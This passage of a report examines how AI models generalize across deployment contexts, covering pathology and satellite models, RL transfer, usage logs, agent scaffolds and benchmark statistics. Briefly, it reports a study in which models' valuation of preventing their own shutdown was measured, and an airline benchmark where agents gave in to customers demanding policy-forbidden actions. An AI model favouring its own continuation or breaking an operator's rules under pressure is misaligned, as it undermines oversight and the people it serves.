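Later training can also reduce the advantage. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) notes that training a model on a target dataset can improve its accuracy on that dataset while making it less robust to distribution shifts. This matters for general-purpose models because developers usually train them further after the broad initial stage.

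### Pathology models and the hospital signature

Pathology offers a closer test of the objection because it has both large pretrained models and well-documented differences between sites. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories cut, stain and scan in different ways. Several groups have pretrained large models, called pathology foundation models, on up to millions of slides, and others can adapt these models to many diagnostic tasks.

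Foundation models seem to lose less performance than narrower models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models with two conventional networks. The researchers grouped similar images into clusters and held out whole clusters, so that the test images differed from those used to train each classifier. The stronger medium-sized and large foundation models lost about 0.07 in AUC on average, while conventional networks and some earlier or smaller foundation models lost up to 0.36.

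Model size explained little of this. The correlation between a model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and its AUC on the held-out clusters was 0.22, and the gains levelled off at roughly 600 million parameters. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025), which used data from outside the models' training sets, also suggests that the diversity of training data matters more than its volume.

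In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) recoloured images from one public dataset to imitate five hospitals with different stains. A foundation model recovered part of the accuracy lost to staining but not the accuracy lost when the magnification changed. They then tested images from 150 patients at other institutions, taken at a different magnification. Every method did no better than chance, including their own, which had reached an AUC of 0.906 on the imitation hospitals. They warn against treating a simulated shift as an estimate of performance in deployment. The same warning applies to the encouraging result from clusters, since clusters are not real hospitals either.

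A different way to test the objection is to check whether broad pretraining has made the models ignore the hospital. A foundation model converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gives similar images similar lists. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models using 2,000 small images that covered five cancer types and five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 others with the closest embeddings, and they calculated:

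robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, worse than the 0.84 of the version it replaced. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

De Jong and colleagues tested whether diagnoses depended on the centre by examining the neighbours that led a nearest-neighbour classifier to misclassify images. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of those neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. Images from the same centre were therefore leading the classifier to the wrong cancer type.

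Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended this work to 20 models and found robustness deficits in all of them. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the team work, describes a case in which a diagnostic model confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the sample came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. The diagnostic model was built on a large pretrained model, but it still relied on the same kind of shortcut as in the scanner example.

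The same research contains some of the better evidence for the objection. Larger models trained on more diverse data did best, as did models trained on images and text reports together. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692, from an earlier version of the study, between the amount of training data and robustness. Broader training appears to reduce dependence on the hospital, but every model still showed some.

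An average also hides which patients remain at risk. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) scored every image separately. The score is positive if an image is closer to images of the same tissue type from other hospitals than to images of a different tissue type from its own hospital. On the Camelyon images, the median score was positive for 13 of 20 pathology models. Virchow2 had the highest median, but 12.9% of its images still scored at or below zero, compared with 99.3% for the worst model. Medians were higher on two other datasets, but for every model the lowest-scoring tenth of images still had a negative average score.

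Grisi and colleagues also included DINOv2-B, a general image model pretrained on ordinary photographs. Its median on Camelyon was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it was the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue. One possible explanation is that a model pretrained on slides learns about laboratories as well as disease, since such training captures any recurring pattern in the data. If so, more data of the same kind would strengthen what the model learns about both.

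Targeted training can do better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training aimed at stain and scanner differences improved every model tested. Scores rose towards 0.9 on a revised robustness index with a maximum of 1, and the models remained about as good at separating tissue types. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* similarly found, on a smaller scale, that several foundation models performed well on new stains and scanners, especially when the researchers added a few slides with varied stains to the training data. In both cases, somebody had identified stain and scanner differences as a problem before the training began.

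Even the largest pathology models are narrow compared with Claude or ChatGPT, so we can't infer from these results how much of the gap remains for a frontier language model. The results do show that a large and varied training set can still leave a model sensitive to where its data came from.

### Maps and camera traps

The evidence from satellite mapping is thinner, partly because researchers rarely test models in comparable ways. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reviewed 152 papers and reports that their benchmarks differ in geographic coverage, label quality and even the definition of success. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, ran 100 models under fixed conditions. When they compared pairs of the ten best classification models on one dataset, the uncertainty ranges overlapped 73% of the time. Bigger models were not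 always better. But their comparison is not a test on held-out regions, so it doesn't settle whether broad pretraining helps in a new country.

*Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), which draws on the crop-mapping project WorldCereal, recommends withholding whole regions or countries from training to test whether broad training removes the problem. *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) did this with Prithvi 2.0, a geospatial foundation model. Using a flood dataset, the researchers measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image in the model's embeddings. The average was 4.03 for ordinary test images and 6.41 for images from held-out regions. Training the whole model on the flood data reduced these distances to 2.08 and 2.98, but the held-out regions were still further away. These distances don't measure accuracy, so they show only that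 broad pretraining had not made new regions look like familiar ones to the model.

Miller and colleagues' older results suggest that the benefit depends on what the pretraining data have in common with the new sites. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on satellite images did better in both familiar and shifted conditions, but they stayed on the same line as models without pretraining. On camera-trap images, pretrained models followed a different line. The researchers guess that ordinary photographs show objects from many angles, which helps with a new camera's viewpoint. Satellite images are always taken from above, so the same variety may help less.

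People who build camera-trap models still expect them to perform worse at new locations. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) predicts some loss for almost any model when the site, cameras and vegetation are new. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites an evaluation of camera-trap platforms on users' own images, which found that the platforms generally missed many animals of a given species and that most users would still have to check the results. Neither the prediction nor the evaluation is a controlled comparison of broad and narrow models. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that researchers should test models over the life of a deployment, because the usual test at new locations is not quite what ecologists need.

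### Gains on nearby problems, losses on distant ones

Language models have much broader training than any of these systems, but developers then train them further on selected tasks, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested how far the benefit of this training extends.

They started with 44,785 problems, mostly in mathematics, and used a separate language model to place problems with similar meanings close together. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 tightly clustered problems. Then they sorted the remaining problems into five groups by distance from the training set and tested the models on 80 from each. The table gives each model's change in accuracy from before this training, in percentage points.

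| Distance from the training problems | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

A test on nearby problems would have shown an improvement in both models and missed the losses. But with 80 problems in each group, the losses amount to only three problems for the smaller model and two for the larger, which could easily be chance. The steady decline across all five groups is stronger evidence than either loss, although the two models don't confirm it independently because they answered the same problems.

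The training set was also deliberately narrow, and both models are tiny by current standards. Frontier developers train on far more varied tasks, which should extend the benefit to more kinds of work. The experiment is best read as showing that broad pretraining does not guarantee that later gains will transfer.

Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models on either a benchmark's training questions or its test questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.72% when trained on the training questions and 91.87% when trained on the test questions. They conclude that unseen questions from the same benchmark no longer reveal much about generalization. The problem resembles testing a biomass map on plots next to the training plots. But when they trained the models to imitate written solutions instead, seeing the test questions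 gave an advantage of roughly 5% to 36% across four benchmarks. The near-zero advantage under reinforcement learning may therefore partly reflect how little models memorize with that method.

### Which of the three claims holds up

The evidence indicates that broader training raises average accuracy at new sites, and variety in the data seems to account for more of that gain than the number of parameters. The evidence that broader training closes the gap is weaker, because the gap narrows mainly where the training data already resemble the new context, and in pathology some of it remained in every model.

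The predictability of a gap does not appear to depend on scale. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, old methods such as logistic regression fell on the same lines as deep networks. Pretraining tightened the pattern for camera traps, where the line explained 88% of the variation among pretrained models and 54% among the others, but not for the hospitals in Camelyon17.

Where models' scores on two tests fall along a line, a developer could still use the line to predict one score from the other. Suppose a company has scored 20 earlier models on a standard benchmark and on legal questions from Brazilian users. It could fit a line to those scores and use the next model's benchmark score to predict how it will do on the legal questions. The prediction might fail if the new model's training differed in some important way, for instance by including many more Brazilian legal documents. The company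 would also have to test the earlier models on Brazilian legal questions before it could fit the line.

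## What counts as a site when uses are open-ended

The company in the Brazilian example could fit its line only because somebody had already decided that legal questions from Brazilian users were a context worth testing. Researchers who validate a hospital model rarely have to make that decision. A health ministry can list every hospital in a country, researchers can pick some at random, and anyone who doubts the result can return to the same hospital a year later. A test at one hospital also covers its patients, scanners and working habits together. The boundary isn't perfect, since Zech and colleagues' network could distinguish Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department, but people broadly agree on where one hospital ends and the next begins.

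A general-purpose model has no complete list of sites where it will be used. Users will invent some of its uses after release, and even the familiar uses don't divide neatly into sites. When a lawyer in São Paulo asks about a lease, her question could be classed as legal work, Portuguese, professional use or use of a particular app. Each category groups her with different people, so a tester has to choose among them before defining what counts as a new context.

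### Breaking a context into facets

One way to count contexts is to divide them into facets, the separate respects in which two uses can differ. The table applies seven facets to questions about Brazilian law.

| Facet | Two uses that differ in it |
|---|---|
| Users | A lawyer who would notice a wrong statute; a tenant who would not |
| Task | Explaining a lease; drafting a court filing |
| Language | Portuguese; English with Portuguese legal terms |
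| Product and system prompt (the product's standing instructions to the model) | A general chat app; a legal app that tells the model to cite statutes |
| Tools and permissions | No tools; a search tool and permission to send email |
| Operator (the organisation running the product) | A law firm that reviews every answer; a start-up that reviews none |
| Time | Before a change in tenancy law; after it |

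If a developer uses only five facets and divides them coarsely, into 5 languages, 4 user groups, 10 tasks, 3 interfaces and 2 tool settings, there are 1,200 cells. At 100 conversations per cell, somebody would have to grade 120,000, and distinguishing ten operators would raise that to 1.2 million.

The developer can test fifty well-chosen cells instead of all of them and still cover every pairing of settings from any two facets, such as every language with every task and every task with every interface. Those fifty would miss many failures that occur only when three settings coincide. Testing one facet at a time needs even fewer tests but is riskier, because it can miss combinations like the region and year for which the satellite model failed in Africa.

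What it means to say that a model generalizes also depends on the choice of facets. A model might answer 90% of coding and legal questions correctly in English, and 90% of coding questions in Portuguese, but only 60% of legal questions in Portuguese. If the four groups are equally large, sorting by language gives 90% for English and 75% for Portuguese, and sorting by task gives 90% for coding and 75% for law. Neither breakdown shows the 60% accuracy that a lawyer in São Paulo would get on legal questions in Portuguese.

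*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) traces the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a word that covers green emeralds examined before some future date and blue emeralds first examined after it. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, a high score on a legal benchmark fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at legal questions that come with the relevant text attached". Asking more questions of the same kind can't show which description is right, so a tester has to vary the feature on which they differ, here by removing the text.

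Reynolds's practical rule is to hold out whatever the claim is about. A claim about new offices requires testing on whole offices that were not used in development, and a claim about next year requires testing on data from a later period. Extra replies from one model make the estimate for that model more precise but provide no evidence about another model.

### One facet at a time

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied only the kind of text a model was writing. They asked five models to choose between two options, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices across two main experiments.

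In one experiment, each model compared every pair of 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy, 20 times per context and in both orders. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether two contexts led to different choices. The choices differed in 37% of 300 comparisons. The researchers also ran controls on one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Its choices differed in 37% of comparisons between contexts, 10% when the researchers only reworded the prompt, and 5% when they changed the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the significance level they used, so the temperature result is roughly consistent with no effect.

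Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, did so in 15. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show no sign that more capable models change their choices less often.

The other experiment used 50 outcomes, including averting a death, receiving a sum of money and preventing the model's own shutdown. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate how strongly it favoured each outcome. The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure exaggerates the typical change,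 because the largest of five noisy estimates exceeds the smallest even if context has no effect. Comparing contexts two at a time gives a ratio of 1.55.

Some of the shifts involved issues that safety testers care about. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death. It did so for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a vlog, and for none otherwise.

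These were forced choices in English, and a model may act differently from how it answers them. The vlog task also required the model to speak as the user, so part of the change may come from the model guessing what the user would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. The results are still evidence against treating a bare question as a neutral test. In the country experiment, all five models leaned further towards the Global North without a surrounding task than they did on average across contexts. A bare question is itself a context, and perhaps an unusual one, since people mostly use models for some task.

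The models' preference for saving a life over receiving money generalized to nearly every context. The amount of money they treated as equivalent to a life varied, so a safety argument that relied on that amount would need a separate test for each context.

### Where to draw the boundary

A developer whose model is already in use can use its logs to define the contexts. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, sorted conversations from its chat app and from Cowork, a product for longer tasks, by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Such shares are the closest equivalent to a list of hospitals with their patient numbers, and they come from real behaviour instead of a tester's guess.

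The list changes quickly, though. Personal use rose from about 35% of these conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The March edition drew on a single week, 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026), so a test set drawn from that week would have missed the April surge. According to NeuronFeed, the ten most common tasks that February made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, down from 24% in November 2025, so a developer who tested only those ten would have left out about four-fifths of use.

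Testers also can't easily return to a cluster as they would to a hospital. In September 2025, Anthropic put coding at 36% of its Claude.ai sample. In June 2026, code and technical work made up about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic had changed how it classified outputs between the two reports, so we can't tell from these figures how much coding declined. The data also don't determine which categories to use. In January, Anthropic (2026) had described use along five other dimensions: skills, task complexity, Claude's autonomy, its success and the purpose of the conversation.

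Clusters can also merge uses that differ in important ways. Blog posts form one category in the June data, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of discussion. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, the median session contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users also left more decisions to the model when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model, Sonnet. Different people may choose each product, but a tester who sampled blog posts from the chat app would learn little about how a model writes one with minimal human input.

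Even a good sample of logs reflects the habits of one company's customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that, in a study of research use, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. A test weighted by sessions would therefore give data analysis more weight than one weighted by researchers' time.

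Automated driving suggests a different approach, in which the developer declares the conditions a system is meant to work in, including geography, weather, roads and traffic. These conditions are called the system's operational design domain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the domain as part of the safety claim, so that extending the claim beyond the domain requires new evidence. This approach is attractive for general-purpose AI because a test can contradict a claim like "safe for summarising English-language contracts, without tools", but can hardly contradict "safe" on its own.

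The record of self-driving cars also shows how declared domains can mislead. California required companies to report disengagements, the occasions when a test car left automated mode. These reports couldn't reliably rank the companies, because each had chosen its own vehicles, routes and conditions, and a low rate could mean a better system or easier roads. Lin and colleagues consider studies that compare crashes per mile under matched conditions to be stronger evidence, such as one covering 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver. AI developers could similarly choose domains in which their models do well. Declaring a domain also doesn't keep people inside it, and somebody will paste a medical report into the contract summariser unless the product prevents it.

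A third proposal, *DICE* (Shrivastava, 2025), starts from what the people affected want to know. It separates dimensions of behaviour that matter almost everywhere from those that a particular group of stakeholders must define. The general ones are faithfulness to instructions, coherence, robustness to rewording, honesty about gaps in knowledge, and efficiency. Accuracy is not among them because some uses, such as creative writing, have no correct answer. A psychiatrist who wants a model to conduct preliminary assessments might add harm prevention and sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is harmful.

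This would probably catch failures that a general benchmark misses, but the psychiatrist's dimensions specify what to measure without specifying which patients, languages or conversations to measure it on. Two clinics might also choose different dimensions, and then nobody could compare their results. *DICE* is a position paper without an experiment, so it offers no evidence that stakeholders would choose dimensions that predict failures.

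The downstream product is the closest match to a hospital. A law firm's research assistant, for example, has a name, an owner, a specific system prompt, known tools and a log of requests, so researchers can sample it and return to it later. But most such products don't exist yet when the developer must decide whether to release the underlying model, and each may change whenever its operator edits the prompt. The largest products also don't narrow the range of uses much, since ChatGPT alone covers nearly all of them.

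For a release decision, usage clusters seem the most practical starting point, because the logs exist before the new model does. The clusters need to be split by product, and by language where there is enough data. The developer should then limit its claims from the results to a declared domain. For a company deciding whether to install the model, the downstream product is the better unit, because the company knows which product it will use.

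### Whether the scaffold belongs to the model

Agents, models that act through tools over many steps, make the boundary of a site harder to draw. An agent needs a scaffold (the prompts, tools and feedback loops around the model) and a token budget, which limits how many fragments of text it can read and write. The same model can do much better with a different scaffold. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites one case in which installing missing software packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%, and another in which better scaffolds raised scores on a programming benchmark by as much as 20%. On multi-step cyberattacks, each tenfold increase in the token budget, up to 50 million tokens, improved performance by roughly the same amount.

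Kirgis and colleagues argue that the classification depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure a model's general ability to attack computers, a budget that stops the agent halfway makes the measurement wrong. If it is supposed to measure one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the measurement may be accurate but may not apply to people with a larger budget.

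A workable rule is to classify a setting by who can change it after release. If a company sells an agent with a fixed scaffold and budget, both are part of the system under test. If it sells access to the bare model, customers choose the scaffold and budget, so both are part of the context, like language or task. Attackers choose them too and may spend heavily, so a test of dangerous capability should report results at several budgets.

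Records of what the agent did at each step can also reveal a facet that is not visible in the score. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under an airline's written policy. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty, for example because the answer key contradicted the policy. Excluding these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them.

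They then looked at 13 valid tasks in which the customer pressed for something the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, and a language model did the judging. Still, a difference that large would matter to an airline with persistent customers, and testers would see it only if they had treated the customer's behaviour as a facet.

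### When inputs depend on the model

A statement such as "2% of replies contain a serious error" has to refer to some population of conversations. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that open-ended use may not supply one. Anyone can define a probability distribution over all possible inputs, but that is no evidence that future inputs will follow it. What a user types next may depend on the model's last reply, the interface and the surrounding workflow. An average score can't serve as a guarantee without good reason to think that the test conversations represent that process.

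The dependence is visible if we write out the probability of a whole conversation:

P(conversation) = product over turns t of U(xₜ | everything before xₜ) × M(yₜ | everything before yₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's message at turn t and yₜ is the model's reply. U describes how users write, and M describes how the model responds. Because "everything before xₜ" includes the model's earlier replies, replacing M changes the messages users send, even if U stays the same.

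Suppose 100 people each ask a tax question, and two models both make errors in 1% of first replies and 10% of replies to follow-up questions. The old model's answers are dull, and only 10 people ask one follow-up each, so we expect 1 + 1 = 2 errors. The new model's answers are more inviting, and 60 people ask one follow-up each, so we expect 1 + 6 = 7 errors. The new model is no worse at either kind of question, but it gets more follow-ups, so a test with the old model's mix of messages would predict 2 errors instead of 7.

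Any assumed distribution of uses needs evidence, but past use can still inform forecasts. Hospitals have a milder form of the same problem, since doctors may order different X-rays once a model reads them, yet nobody concludes that validation is pointless. Use of general-purpose models also has strong regularities. Anthropic found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and a new model probably wouldn't change when people eat. Forecasts are most reliable for first messages, because users write them before seeing any reply. They are less reliable for later turns, and least reliable for long agent sessions, in which the model's own actions produce most of what it reads next.

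Mukundan and colleagues allow that a bounded workflow may justify assuming a distribution of inputs. For example, a tool that summarises one hospital's discharge letters receives letters that mostly don't depend on its earlier summaries. For other uses, they recommend testing scenarios and a range of plausible environments, which supports narrower claims. A developer could also check the assumption by using one model's logs to predict its successor's conversations, then comparing the prediction with the actual conversations.

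### Results that do not join up

Even a developer with well-chosen contexts usually has separate pieces of evidence to connect. A benchmark measures the model, another study measures a product built on it, and a third measures how well people catch the product's mistakes. Reynolds argues that each result can be sound while the conclusion drawn from all of them is not. Where C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making C₁ and then C₂:

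Warranted(C₁) and Warranted(C₂) do not imply Warranted(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Reynolds checks whether two results can be combined by comparing the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period in each. In one hypothetical example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos from a research product. These results don't establish that the final memos are reliable. If the product fails to retrieve a controlling case for one request in five, a fifth of the memos are defective even though both results are true, because the benchmark never tested retrieval and the lawyers were looking for fabricated citations.

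Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Combining results can also give a wrong prediction when all five descriptions match. Suppose two systems each draft 500 memos. The system with the lower benchmark score makes 90 errors, all invented citations, and lawyers catch every one. The system with the higher score makes 10 errors, all omitted cases, and lawyers catch none. Overall, lawyers catch 90% of the errors. Applying that rate to the higher-scoring system predicts that one error will remain, but all 10 do, while the lower-scoring system has none left.

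The correct calculation, for a draft outcome d, is:

P(final error | score) = sum over d of P(final error | d, score) × P(d | score)

Using the overall catch rate replaces P(final error | d, score) with P(final error | d). This is safe if the benchmark score provides no further information about whether lawyers will catch an error in the draft. In the example, it provides a great deal because the systems make different kinds of error.

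Reynolds anticipates the objection that this is obvious and concedes that existing theories of test validity already have room for it. The contribution is a procedure for finding the gaps. A more serious limitation is that counterexamples show that a chain can break, but not how often. Miller and colleagues found straight-line relationships between models' scores on two tests, which is evidence that some links hold well. They ran many models through both tests to find them, and Reynolds would require the same of anyone who claims that a legal benchmark predicts errors in a firm's memos. Testing one model on one firm's requests can't establish that claim, because the model's benchmark score is the same for every request.

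A firm can still use a study of that kind to make its own decision. Reynolds imagines a firm in Ontario that tests a frozen version of its assistant, with lawyers reviewing the memos, on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about reasonable notice. The firm will tolerate defects in at most 3% of final memos. In the invented results, 1 of the 200 termination memos is defective, and the upper confidence limit of 2.35% is within the tolerance. Of the 200 notice memos, 18 are defective, and even the lower confidence limit of 5.90% exceeds the tolerance. The firm can therefore use the assistant for requests about termination clauses but not for those about reasonable notice, although almost anyone outside the firm would have treated "Ontario employment law" as a single context.

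This evidence replaces the benchmark for the firm's purposes but doesn't confirm the benchmark, and the developer could not have collected the evidence before release. The developer can still make the firm's study easier to design by publishing results in enough detail. If the developer reports only an average legal score, the firm can't tell whether the model tends to invent citations, which its lawyers will probably catch, or to omit controlling cases, which they may not.

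## What a benchmark score estimates and how to test on held-out contexts

Most published benchmark results are a single percentage, and readers have to guess which other questions it applies to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that the same percentage can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

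If a model answers 200 questions ten times each and always gets the same 160 right and the same 40 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. Another 200 questions from the same source would contain a few more or a few fewer hard ones, so its generalized accuracy could plausibly be from 74% to 86%.

In general, for n questions with r runs of each, the squared standard errors are:

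benchmark accuracy: W / (n × r)

generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (n × r)

W measures how much the model's results vary when it answers the same question repeatedly, and B measures how much its chance of success varies between questions. In the example, W is zero and B is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Only adding more questions would reduce the B / n term, so running every question a hundred times would not help.

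Whether an evaluation estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy can change the result of a comparison. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also says that the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

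### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. Its simplest version for a benchmark is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

Here p is the chance that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a population of questions and estimates them along with the models' abilities.

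The researchers applied the method to 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's scores were similar to simple averages, but its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. Part of that precision comes from extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution. If those assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow, though the method provides some ways to check them.

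The estimated difficulties show that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Picking questions that experts consider hard may therefore not make a test harder for models.

The method also separates variation between questions (B) from variation across repeated attempts at the same question (W). The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, results varied more between questions but were more consistent when a model answered the same question repeatedly. A user could therefore learn which table questions to avoid. That would be harder with the logic task, where a model is more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and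 wrong on another.

### Similar questions are not deployment

Generalized accuracy still estimates performance on a narrow population of questions. For GPQA-Diamond, that population is expert-written science questions with known answers. It doesn't include the requests of a chemist at work, which may omit a reagent, come with a blurred lab report or depend on an earlier reply. In the terms used for hospital models, generalized accuracy is a careful form of internal validation.

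NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. In August 2026, NIST announced a separate framework, TEVV-Athlon, for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. Evaluators are meant to adapt it to each application (NIST, 2026).

Neither of the two accuracies includes the spread between deployment contexts. Mixed models can include it, but they can predict results in an untested context only if the tester treats the contexts as random draws, as NIST treats the questions. By contrast, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used mixed models to compare answers to the same prompts under different product conditions, including search. It treated search as a named condition, so the mixed models can estimate the effect of search but can't predict results under a condition that nobody tested.

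### Predicting the next context

Suppose a developer tests k contexts with n questions in each and r runs of each question. If C is the variance between contexts, the squared standard error of the average becomes:

C / k + B / (k × n) + W / (k × n × r)

More questions and runs shrink the last two terms but leave C / k unchanged. If the contexts really differ, the average over a few of them is still uncertain, even with a huge test set.

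A customer usually cares about one new context, and the standard prediction interval for its score is:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The mean is the average of the k context scores, and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and it is larger when s is estimated from fewer contexts. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for how much the new context's score may differ from the average, and the 1/k accounts for uncertainty about the average.

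Suppose a model answers 500 questions in each of eight contexts and scores 86%, 86%, 85%, 81%, 81%, 78%, 73% and 70%. The mean is 80%, the standard deviation s is 6 points, and the critical value t for a 95% interval is 2.36.

Pooling all 4,000 questions and ignoring the contexts gives an interval of 79% to 81%, which is a fair estimate for new questions from the same eight contexts. The interval for the average over all contexts of this kind is wider, at 80 ± 2.36 × 6 / √8, or 75% to 85%. For a ninth context, the interval is 80 ± 2.36 × 6 × √(1 + 1/8), or 65% to 95%. All three calculations are correct, but a customer in the ninth context who saw only "80%, plus or minus 1" would be badly misled.

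The next table shows how the two wider intervals would change with the number of contexts if the mean and spread stayed the same.

| Contexts tested | Average over all such contexts | One new context |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70–90% | 59–100% |
| 8 | 75–85% | 65–95% |
| 20 | 77–83% | 67–93% |
| 50 | 78–82% | 68–92% |

The average becomes steadily more precise as contexts are added, but the forecast for one new context hardly improves after 20 contexts, because the contexts differ. To narrow it further, the developer would have to make the model's performance more even across contexts, or find a variable that explains the differences, such as language, and forecast separately for each of its values. In the first row, the formula gives an upper limit of 101%, which the table cuts to 100%. Near 0% or 100%, calculating in log-odds and converting back works better.

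Some of the spread is noise. With 500 questions per context, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so most of the 6 points reflects real differences. With 50 questions per context, chance would produce about 5.7 points, so a spread of 6 would be almost no evidence that the contexts differ.

### When the next context is a different kind of thing

The formula assumes that scores across contexts roughly follow a bell curve and, more importantly, that the contexts are exchangeable. Contexts are exchangeable if, before seeing any scores, we have no reason to expect the ninth to differ from the other eight.

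Developers can easily break this assumption by testing where data are plentiful, because the model often does well there. Customers can break it by doing something new, such as giving an agent permission to move money when all eight tested contexts were conversations. Attackers break it on purpose by looking for contexts in which the model fails. In each case the interval will probably be too optimistic, and no one could detect this from the eight scores.

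When contexts overlap, k can be smaller than the number of contexts. If a developer creates eight contexts by combining four tasks with two languages, k is 2 instead of 8 for a claim about a third language. If the average is 84% in English and 76% in Portuguese, t is 12.7 and the prediction interval is 80 ± 88 points, which covers the entire scale, so two languages are too few to predict a third by this method.

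### Running a held-out test

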